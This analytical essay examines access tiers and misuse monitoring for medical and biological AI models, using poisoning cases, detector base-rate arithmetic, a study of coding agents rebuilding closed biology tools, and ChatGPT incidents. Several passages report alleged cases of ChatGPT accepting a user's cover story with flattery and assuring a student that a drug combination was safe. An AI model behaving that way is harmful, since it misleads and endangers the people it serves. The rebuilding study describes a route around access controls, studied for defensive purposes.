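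The case came to light when the medical examiner's office told the police that the death looked suspicious, and the search records became part of the evidence only afterwards. Prosecutors may not be able to use all of them. KROC-AM News' *Some Evidence Suppressed in Mayo Clinic Doctor Murder Case* reports that the judge found that the warrants for the contents of 13 devices from Bowman's home did not meet constitutional requirements. That ruling excluded the browsing histories on those devices, along with material about toxic substances. An earlier ruling had allowed the records of his online activity through the university.

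Wybitul hopes identity checks will deter misuse by leaving a trail. According to Court TV's *Discretionary review is not warranted*, prosecutors also say Bowman's browsing history included a search about police and search history, and a visit to an article on whether courts can use such records. If this is true, Bowman knew at some point that his searches left a trail, but he may have started to worry about it only after the other searches.

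In 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the indictment charging Bowman with first- and second-degree murder. The judge found that prosecutors had committed misconduct before the grand jury, but that it had not affected Bowman's substantial rights. The Minnesota Court of Appeals then declined to review that decision, according to KROC-AM News' *Appeals Court Denies Bowman Petition*, though he can challenge the indictment again if a jury convicts him. He remained in jail with bail set at $2 million. Court TV's *Judge refuses to dismiss case against Mayo Clinic poison expert* reports that the court had not set a trial date when the judge upheld the indictment.

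If the allegations are true, an access tier would have let Bowman in. He had a licence, a job that required him to look up poisons, and affiliations with two respected institutions. His licence was still active the day after prosecutors charged him. This is understandable, since a charge is not a conviction, but it shows that a licence may not reflect recent events.

The complaint also alleges that he suggested a rare immune disease while his wife was in hospital. Tests for it were inconclusive. Training normally makes an answer safer to give, because a trained person is less likely to misapply it. But someone who means harm could use the same training to help mislead the doctors.

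A poison specialist already knows a great deal about poisons, so mistakenly giving one access to a model's knowledge of them may do little extra damage. The mistake is more serious when a credential gives access to subjects its holder never studied, for example if a doctor's licence gave access to advanced virology.

### Why one case can't give a rate

Estimating how often poison specialists become poisoners requires knowing how many have done so and how many specialists there are in total. The Bowman case provides at most one example of a specialist who became a poisoner, and it doesn't show the total number of specialists.

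Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people had held similar jobs and investigators had checked all of them. If they found one poisoner, the estimated rate would be 1 in 2,000, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 79,000 to about 1 in 360 because a count of one is so sensitive to chance. If the jury acquitted the only suspect, the best estimate would be zero, but the data would still be compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 670.

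The real uncertainty is larger than this because nobody chose a group of specialists in advance and followed them. The case drew attention because a poison expert accused of poisoning is unusual, and the thousands of specialists who never harm anyone don't make the news. There is also an error in the other direction, because the count misses poisonings that doctors mistake for illness. Harold Shipman, for example, killed patients for 27 years before the police arrested him.

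Other kinds of professional misconduct are more common than poisoning, but they are a poor guide to it. A nurse who takes opioids from the ward may be addicted, and a receptionist who opens a neighbour's file may only be curious. The number of people who do such things would help anyone running an access tier judge how often authorised people abuse access, but it would be far too high as an estimate of how many want to poison somebody. It would also leave out everyone whose employer never noticed the misconduct.

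### What a licence does to the odds

A licence can be useful without revealing anyone's intentions. It's enough if people who mean harm are less likely to hold one than people who don't. Let M be the share of harmful users who can pass the check, and L the share of legitimate users who can. Then:

odds of harm among verified users = odds among all users × M/L

Suppose that 20 of a million users intend harm. If 5% of the harmful users and 60% of the legitimate ones can pass the check, the tier admits one harmful user and about 600,000 legitimate ones. The share of harmful users falls from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 600,000, a twelvefold improvement. These percentages are invented, but the improvement depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. If both groups pass at the same rate, the developer learns nothing about users' purposes from the check, however carefully staff carry it out.

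M probably varies a lot with the subject. An angry relative who wants to misuse a household medicine is unlikely to be a pharmacist, but someone who wants to misuse a hospital drug may well work in a hospital, because the drug is kept there. Someone planning a biological attack would benefit from scientific training, so a scientific credential may distinguish attackers from researchers less well than the difficulty of earning it suggests.

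Under this formula, a cautious developer could also easily make the mistake of tightening checks in a way that excludes legitimate users without preventing any harm. Suppose the developer demands more paperwork, and the share of legitimate users who pass drops from 60% to 30% while the one harmful insider still gets through. The tier now admits 300,000 legitimate users instead of 600,000, along with the same harmful one.

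### Borrowed, forged and shared credentials

Anyone can look up a licence number in a public register, so it has the same weakness as the identifiers that OpenEvidence asks for. The developer needs evidence that the number belongs to the user, such as confirmation from the employer or an identity document that matches the register entry.

Forged certificates are a similar problem. A developer who asks the issuing body whether a certificate is genuine has better evidence than one who accepts a scanned copy. Checking is harder with certificates from abroad, especially if the issuing body doesn't answer enquiries or the developer's staff don't know what a genuine one looks like.

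Checking the certificate more carefully doesn't catch borrowed credentials, because they are real. A doctor might lend a login to a student, or a relative might use a laptop that a pharmacist left open at home. Most people who do this probably mean no harm, but the developer can't tell who is asking. If borrowing meant that 20% of harmful users got in rather than 5%, the tier in the example would admit four of them instead of one.

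Shared accounts cause trouble even when everyone who uses them is entitled to. On a busy ward, staff may leave one person logged in all night because logging in separately takes too long. They may all be qualified nurses, so the tier still establishes competence. But the login no longer shows which nurse is using the model, and the audit trail that Wybitul wants for investigations could point to the wrong one. A hospital can reduce sharing by making individual logins quick, for instance with a card that staff tap on a reader, while adding more passwords would probably increase it.

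### Legitimate users without credentials

Someone caring for an elderly parent may handle a dozen medicines a day, some of them dangerous if the parent's kidneys are failing. The carer has a better reason to ask about toxicity than many doctors do, but has no professional licence. The same is true of patients who manage their own long-term treatment. A harm-reduction worker, who helps people who use drugs avoid overdoses and infections, may have years of experience but no professional registration. In the United States, all of them can call a poison centre without proving anything, so a chatbot that required a licence would be more restrictive than the service it refers them to.

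Clinicians can also fall outside the tier. A nurse may be qualified in a country whose register is on paper, out of date or unknown to the company doing the checks. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities on this problem. That would take time, and the hospitals that wait longest may have the fewest toxicologists to ask instead.

Independent scientists are a harder case. GPT-Rosalind's vetting, for example, is built around organisations, leaving little room for people who work alone. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* uses the term "grey-zone actors" for hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers who handle dangerous biological materials at the edges of the usual safety rules. It describes their intentions as benign or ambiguous and warns that AI may increase their number.

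GovAI worries mainly that this group will cause accidents. Checking competence makes sense for them because a person with no safety training could hurt themselves or others while trying to do something useful. But refusing every question would withhold advice that could prevent an accident. A sensible tier would let the model give anyone information on containment, protective equipment and what to do after a spill, but require evidence of training before it helped with the riskier experiments.

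For carers and patients, too, the developer can only partly separate advice from detail. "Ask your pharmacist before adding this" is safe to tell everyone. But a carer who has already given a double dose at midnight needs an assessment of that dose in that patient, and if the model does not give one, it must be able to refer the carer to someone who will.

### Sponsors, provisional access and liability

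One answer supporters of access tiers give to these objections is to let institutions sponsor people who have no licence. A harm-reduction charity could vouch for its outreach workers, and a university for a visiting scientist. A hospital could give a carer access to detailed information about one patient's medicines until the treatment ends. This kind of sponsorship shows more about the user's purpose than a general licence does, because the hospital knows why the carer needs the information.

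A sponsor can't see private motives any better than an employer can. Sponsorship also gives institutions power over people who have little say. If a charity expects one incident to end everybody's access, it may refuse to sponsor its newest volunteers, who probably have the most questions.

Another answer is provisional access, such as the manual approval that Wybitul suggests. A reviewer might accept a letter from a hospital, grant access only to the subjects the applicant needs and set an expiry date. But someone has to read each application, and a nurse with a poisoned patient can't wait for that, so treatment questions would still need an emergency override, like the exceptions in the clozapine programme.

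An override would be reckless for methods that could start an epidemic, and hardly anyone needs those methods urgently. The developer can therefore make provisional access stricter when one wrong approval could do more harm.

A third proposal is to make the organisation liable when its staff misuse a model. A hospital that might have to pay damages or lose access has a reason to cancel the accounts of staff who leave and to stop people sharing logins, and it can do this better than a developer on another continent. But liability addresses the organisation's negligence more than the individual's intentions, so a careful hospital might owe nothing even if an employee used the model to commit murder. Liability might also lead a small pharmacy to decide that the model isn't worth the legal risk and do without it.

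Liability is a weaker safeguard when the possible harm exceeds what a laboratory could pay. A laboratory with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, whether its negligence causes $5 million of damage or $5 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer might insist on better controls, but no ordinary policy would cover a pandemic. The developer therefore has to vet people before giving them access to knowledge that could help cause one, because compensation afterwards isn't realistic.

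### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Even a perfect check of users protects only the model behind it. Some developers of biological AI tools publish a description of their work but withhold the code, the trained model or the data, partly for commercial reasons and partly to limit misuse (AI Security Institute, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). Anyone who can rebuild the tool from the description doesn't have to pass the developer's check.

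Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested how realistic this is. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, asked AI coding agents to rebuild three tools that design proteins or other molecules, one of which was closed-source. The agents had training data, limited time and computing power, and either the summary or the full text of the paper describing the tool, but no internet access. The researchers then compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one selected function.

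The best agents matched the originals on the two simpler tools, including the closed-source one. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, and some of the high scores on it came from an agent that returned known protein structures instead of designing new ones. Having the full paper rather than just the summary made a modest difference on one tool and no consistent difference on the others.

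The experiment doesn't show that agents can copy a whole tool. Matching the original on one measure is easier than matching it in everything a laboratory would use it for, and a molecule can be chemically valid without doing anything useful in the body. The agents may also have memorized parts of the published work during training. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of this for one of the open-source tools and little for the other two. Three tools are too few for a general conclusion, though the researchers expect agents to get better at the task.

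The result is still a serious problem for access tiers, because the agents reproduced one of the closed tool's functions even though its developer had kept the implementation private. A rebuilt copy wouldn't check for a licence or keep a record for investigators. It could help an independent scientist whom the tier had wrongly excluded, but also someone whom it had rightly kept out.

The researchers gave the agents training data, which an outsider might not have. Muthupandiyan and colleagues see this as a reason to study data controls further. If only vetted laboratories could get the most dangerous pathogen data, a published description of a tool would be less useful to everyone else.

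## Can monitoring find the few harmful users, and does anyone act?

A service that vets its users still lets some harmful people through, and an open service doesn't vet anyone, so both depend partly on spotting misuse as it happens. This is hard because almost everyone who asks about poisons is harmless.

Take an invented example. People ask a medical model 1,000,000 questions about toxicity, and 20 of those questions come from people planning harm. A detector catches 90% of the harmful questions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 18 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only 0.18% of its alerts are true. The general formula is:

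share of alerts that are true = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of questions that are harmful, d is the share of those the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless questions it wrongly flags. When b is this small, reducing f helps much more than raising d. Catching every harmful question would add two true alerts and leave the 10,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless question in 56,000.

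The developer could send every alert to a second check. The last row of the table shows the result if that check still catches 90% of the harmful questions but clears only 90% of the false alerts, instead of 99%.

| Checks | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% |
| Two, with independent errors | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| Two, the second clearing fewer false alerts | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |

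The middle row is probably too optimistic, because two checks of the same conversation tend to make the same mistakes. Both could flag a night nurse's questions about overdoses and miss a poisoner who writes like a nurse. OpenAI's two checks on biology requests, for example, missed more of the same cases than independent checks would have. A human reviewer who sees only the conversation has the same problem. Errors are more likely to be independent if the second check uses different evidence, such as whether the nurse has a patient with a paracetamol result.

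Reviewing 10,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take one person most of a working year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If one in 900 of them asked a question about toxicity each week, the company would get that many alerts every week.

The harm from false alerts depends on the response. If the model asks whether anyone has swallowed something, 10,000 people get a slightly unnecessary question, but if the company calls the police, it sends officers after 10,000 innocent people.

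### Prescription databases

American doctors have worked with large-scale monitoring for years. States run prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are electronic databases that record who prescribes, supplies and receives opioids and other controlled drugs. *Opioid Prescribing Behaviors* reported that 49 states had one. Doctors can look up a patient before prescribing, and some states require them to. Some programmes also send doctors reports they haven't asked for. According to *Opioid deprescribing*, the programmes work better when doctors have to use them.

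*Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain* describes a randomised trial that provides the best evidence that such alerts change behaviour. The trial followed 754 patients who had filled opioid prescriptions from at least three prescribers at three or more pharmacies within three months. Researchers randomly selected some of these patients and sent their prescribers the patients' prescription records and a letter about reducing the risks. Over the next year, the selected patients' numbers of prescribers, pharmacies and opioid prescriptions fell by more than the control group's, with reported differences of 24%, 16% and 15% respectively. The trial didn't measure overdoses.

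Larger studies also find less prescribing. *Exploring Non-Pharmacological Interventions as Part of Multimodal Management to Prevent Opioid Misuse* cites an analysis of 2011 to 2016 data from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The analysis linked monitoring programmes to about 9% fewer opioid prescriptions, and to fewer opioid-related hospital stays and emergency visits.

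It is much less clear that the programmes save lives. *The effectiveness of prescription drug monitoring programs at reducing opioid-related harms* (Rhodes, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 22 studies covering 49 programmes and found only limited evidence that the programmes reduce harm. The studies' results on overdose deaths conflicted.

*2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* describes a more favourable result from 2003 to 2009. Intentional opioid exposures reported to poison centres rose 0.2% a quarter in states with a programme and 1.91% in states without one. A second measure, based on people entering drug treatment, also favoured the programmes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

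*Prescription drug monitoring and drug overdose mortality* (Li, Brady and colleagues, 2014) reports that the national death rate from drug overdoses rose by 96% between 1999 and 2008. Many states set up monitoring programmes in response to the growing problem, which makes comparisons between states hard to interpret. A state with a programme might have more deaths than its neighbour because it had a worse problem to begin with.

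Monitoring may also push people towards drugs that nobody monitors. *Opioid deprescribing* cites research linking monitoring programmes to more heroin overdoses, and *Opioid Prescribing Behaviors* warns that some people who misused prescription opioids may have moved to heroin or illicit fentanyl. In *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues (2022) asked people who use opioids why they had switched. Such accounts can show how a policy contributes to a switch, but not how often it does. A chatbot user who expects a company to review their account could switch even more easily, by downloading an open-weight model.

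Innocent patients can look suspicious too. Someone who breaks a leg on holiday, has surgery at home and then sees a family doctor could easily meet the trial's threshold of three prescribers and three pharmacies. Doctors who refuse a prescription rarely learn whether their suspicion was right, so it is hard to know how often they misjudge patients. But *Opioid deprescribing* reports that using the databases can strain patients' trust in their doctors and leave pain undertreated.

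In the trial, the alert went to a doctor who knew the patient and could talk to them or change a prescription. A reviewer at an AI company usually knows only what is in the user's account, and has fewer good options.

### Callers with an unidentified pill

Poison centres have long identified pills for both worried parents and drug users. A parent might have found the pill in a toddler's hand, or a teenager might have bought it at a party and want to know whether to take it. The answer can protect either of them, but it can also help someone who wants to misuse or sell the drug.

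American centres received 408,711 of these calls in 2013, about half of all their calls for information, according to the *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers*. In 58.6% of them, the pill was a drug with known potential for abuse. The association warns that this label describes the drug, not the caller's intent. If staff had treated each such call as suspected misuse, they would have flagged nearly 240,000 that year, including calls from police officers and frightened parents.

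The number of calls fell sharply in mid-2009, again in late 2010 and late 2011, and kept falling through 2013. These counts can't show whether centres had restricted the service or callers had started using websites that identify pills. Centres in many countries avoid the problem by taking calls only from health professionals, as *A tale of two systems* notes, but this also excludes parents. *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* reports that trained pharmacists at French poison centres can identify tablets at any hour, which helps doctors when a patient can't say what they took.

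### Charles Cullen

A detector can also work well and still protect no one. Charles Cullen, a nurse, killed patients with hospital drugs in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. He confessed to about 40 murders, 29 of them now confirmed, according to 105.7 The Hawk's *Netflix true-crime documentary exposes NJ serial killer cover up*. He is serving 18 consecutive life sentences.

His last employer was Somerset Medical Center in New Jersey. Popular Science's *Killers in the ICU* (2009) describes how a pharmacist there rang the state's poison centre in June 2003, after a patient nearly died from digoxin, a heart drug she wasn't supposed to be taking. The centre's staff suspected a poisoner but had no way to tell who it was.

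The hospital's computerised drug cabinets showed Cullen requesting medicines that nobody had prescribed for the patients, and its record system showed him opening the files of people he wasn't looking after, according to US Deadly Events' *1988 –June 11-June 18, 2003, hospital/nursing home (Cullen) poisonings, NJ, PA*, a compilation of earlier accounts. Because these records came from different systems and pointed to the same nurse, they are much stronger evidence than two readings of one conversation.

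In July, the centre's director, Steven Marcus, warned hospital officials. Fierce Healthcare reports that poison control officials told them "somebody at the hospital was probably killing people", and that the hospital waited more than three months before contacting the police. Cullen killed five more patients in that time. Administrators investigated internally but let him keep working until they dismissed him on 31 October, according to Crime Library.

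The county prosecutor's office began its own investigation that October and phoned the poison centre to ask about digoxin. Bruce Ruck, the centre's managing director, told WOBM that the investigators did not know the centre had already discussed the poisonings with hospital staff.

Earlier employers had also failed to act. The Hospitalist reports that Cullen had lost jobs at several hospitals over misconduct and had faced a criminal investigation into improper medication, but no system passed this history on to the next employer. ProPublica describes hospitals that suspected him of malpractice and let him resign quietly, which left patients elsewhere at risk.

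New Jersey then made reporting compulsory. Its Patient Safety Act of 2004 requires hospitals to report serious preventable harm to the state. A 2005 law requires health employers to report staff they dismiss or restrict for misconduct or incompetence that affects patient care, and to answer truthfully when another health employer asks about them. Health professionals must also report colleagues who pose an imminent danger to patients.

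The hospital's silence, which these laws address, was not the only problem. *Does NJ do enough to protect hospital patients?* (Kane, 2025) reports that Cullen kept working for months after Marcus told state officials about the deaths. In it, Marcus argues that New Jersey still does too little and that someone like Cullen could be killing patients now. In a similar case, police investigated Harold Shipman before his final murders and found nothing. An alert has to reach someone who must act on it and who has the skill and authority to investigate, as well as access to the records that would identify the killer.

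### When chatbot questions come before a death

In August 2026 a South Korean court convicted Kim So-young, aged 20, of murdering two men and injuring three others with sedatives in their drinks, and sentenced her to life imprisonment (The Korea Times, *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks*, 2026). Kim had asked ChatGPT about the risks of the drugs she was using. She said she had only meant to put her victims to sleep. The court accepted that she might not have known at first that the drugs could kill, but found that she later learned this from ChatGPT and other sources.

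The judgment describes Kim's conversations with ChatGPT in detail, according to the Korean newspaper report *수면제로 사람이 죽나”…챗GPT에 남은 ‘모텔 살인’ 김소영 속내* (나, 2026). In December 2025, after one man had lost consciousness, she asked it whether a drug test would detect sleeping pills and antidepressants. She later told it she was worried that the police might suspect her. In January, before meeting another man, she asked whether taking a lot of sleeping pills can kill someone, and ChatGPT replied that in the worst case it can.

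That reply was true, and a good model would say the same to a person who had just swallowed too many pills. It was also a warning to anyone who believed the pills were harmless. Kim's question about the pills was not very suspicious on its own, but she also asked suspicious questions about drug tests and the police. A review of the whole account would therefore have found much more reason for concern than a check of the single question. There seems to be no public account of whether OpenAI's systems flagged any of her messages. The court used the conversations as key evidence of what Kim knew, but only after two men had died. Kim and the prosecutors have both appealed.

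Other cases are still allegations. In November 2026 James Gates, of North Carolina, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had helped his estranged wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026) counts nine legal claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Gates survived the illness, which he attributes to poison. Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

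According to the complaint, she told ChatGPT that she was asking about a poisonous plant to protect herself, because her husband might feed it to her. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that the chatbot told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason". If the allegation is true, the chatbot accepted a cover story, but if not, she may have been a frightened person asking a reasonable question. A reviewer who saw only the conversation could easily get it wrong, because her words fit either case. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police for their investigation, but that statement doesn't show whether its monitoring had flagged anything beforehand.

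Some deaths involve no plan to harm anyone. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died after mixing drugs and alcohol. His mother testified to Congress that ChatGPT had assured him the combination was safe, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

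A monitor that looks for malice would have found none in either case, as the families describe them. These users needed the model to warn them accurately or firmly tell them to speak to a doctor, and removing its knowledge of drug interactions wouldn't have made it do either.

### An account that OpenAI banned

The clearest public record of how an AI company handled an alert concerns guns rather than drugs. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after detecting activity related to gun violence, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*).

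OpenAI admits that it banned the account and didn't notify the police. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) explains in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* that almost everything else is in dispute. Victims and their families allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police, but management decided only to ban the account. OpenAI replies that the conversations didn't meet its higher internal threshold for contacting the police, and denies that particular executives were involved. Nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, or that a report would have prevented the attack.

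The ban resembles what Cullen's earlier employers did. It closed one account but did nothing to protect the people the user might hurt, and OpenAI later disclosed that the user had a second account.

### Who has to act

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Sharma (2026) writes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the case depends on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company. The province is suing under California law, which has recognised a related duty for psychotherapists since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976. But a therapist has usually met the patient and is trained to judge the danger.

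South Korea has no statute that requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crimes, according to 정. A company there could face a negligence claim if it stays silent or a privacy claim if it reports. 정 also points out that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may take on more responsibility than one that never looks. If courts rule that way, some developers might monitor less. A clear legal duty could reduce that risk by setting out when a company must report and protecting it when it does so in good faith, as New Jersey's law does for hospitals.

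For now, OpenAI sets its own rules. The company says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its staff investigate the most serious conversations it flags and notify the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to other people. The user doesn't have to name a target, method and time for a case to qualify. Users can appeal bans.

OpenAI treats a risk to the user differently. ChatGPT gives the user crisis numbers and, in the most serious cases, urges them to seek emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notification. As of April 2026, the company also planned to let adults name a trusted contact. California and New York now require operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but not to call the police.

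OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every 4.5 million of its 900 million weekly users. It says the referrals helped to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figures for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to charges. Outsiders also don't know how many of the referred users were dangerous, or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed, so they can't put real numbers into the arithmetic above.

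Two of the known cases involved explicit talk of killing. In Florida, a man typed a detailed plan to kill his former girlfriend into ChatGPT, and OpenAI told the FBI. He later lost his job and received probation, according to 서울신문's *범죄 예방 vs 사적 감시… 챗GPT에 털어놓은 살인 계획, 오픈AI가 신고* (2026). In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days on an accusation that he had discussed killing his young son and attacking police officers. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Investigators need both sides of a conversation to tell a plan from a fantasy or a story. A poisoner who asks one question about a medicine would probably never reach OpenAI's threshold.

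Reporting is very different where the law requires it. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material they find on their services, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The legal duty explains only part of the difference, because software can match known images much more reliably than it can predict a murder. These reports also go to an organisation whose job is to receive them, and no equivalent organisation exists for reports of worrying questions about sedatives.

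OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, beginning in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The company hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country. The most useful information would be how many alerts its staff reviewed, how many they dismissed, how long they took, and what the police found.

### People who stop asking

Users also learn from every well-publicised referral that a stranger may read what they type. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the conflict between reporting threats and protecting users' confidentiality. Monitoring will put off some people who are planning harm, but also some who have taken an overdose, or who are caring for someone who uses illegal drugs and fear that the police will come.

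Nobody seems to have measured how many people stop asking because they know about the monitoring, but even a small share could matter. Suppose the million questions each come from a different person. The two independent checks catch 16 of the 20 people planning harm, and someone intervenes in time to stop half of them, preventing eight serious injuries. If monitoring deters 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people never ask. If one in 1,000 of them faced a poisoning that good advice would have kept from becoming serious, ten people are seriously harmed. With these invented figures, monitoring causes slightly more serious injuries than it prevents.

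The balance shifts if the planned harm is a mass killing, or if people who are put off ring a poison centre instead. It also depends on what users expect to happen. OpenAI's policy is to offer help to people at risk of suicide and to consider involving the police only for threats to others. This should deter fewer people in crisis than a policy of reporting both, but only if they know about it before they decide whether to ask. A hospital can explain its rules more easily, by telling staff which questions it reviews, who reads them and that asking about an overdose is a normal part of the job. Otherwise a nurse who worries about looking suspicious may guess at the treatment line instead of checking it.
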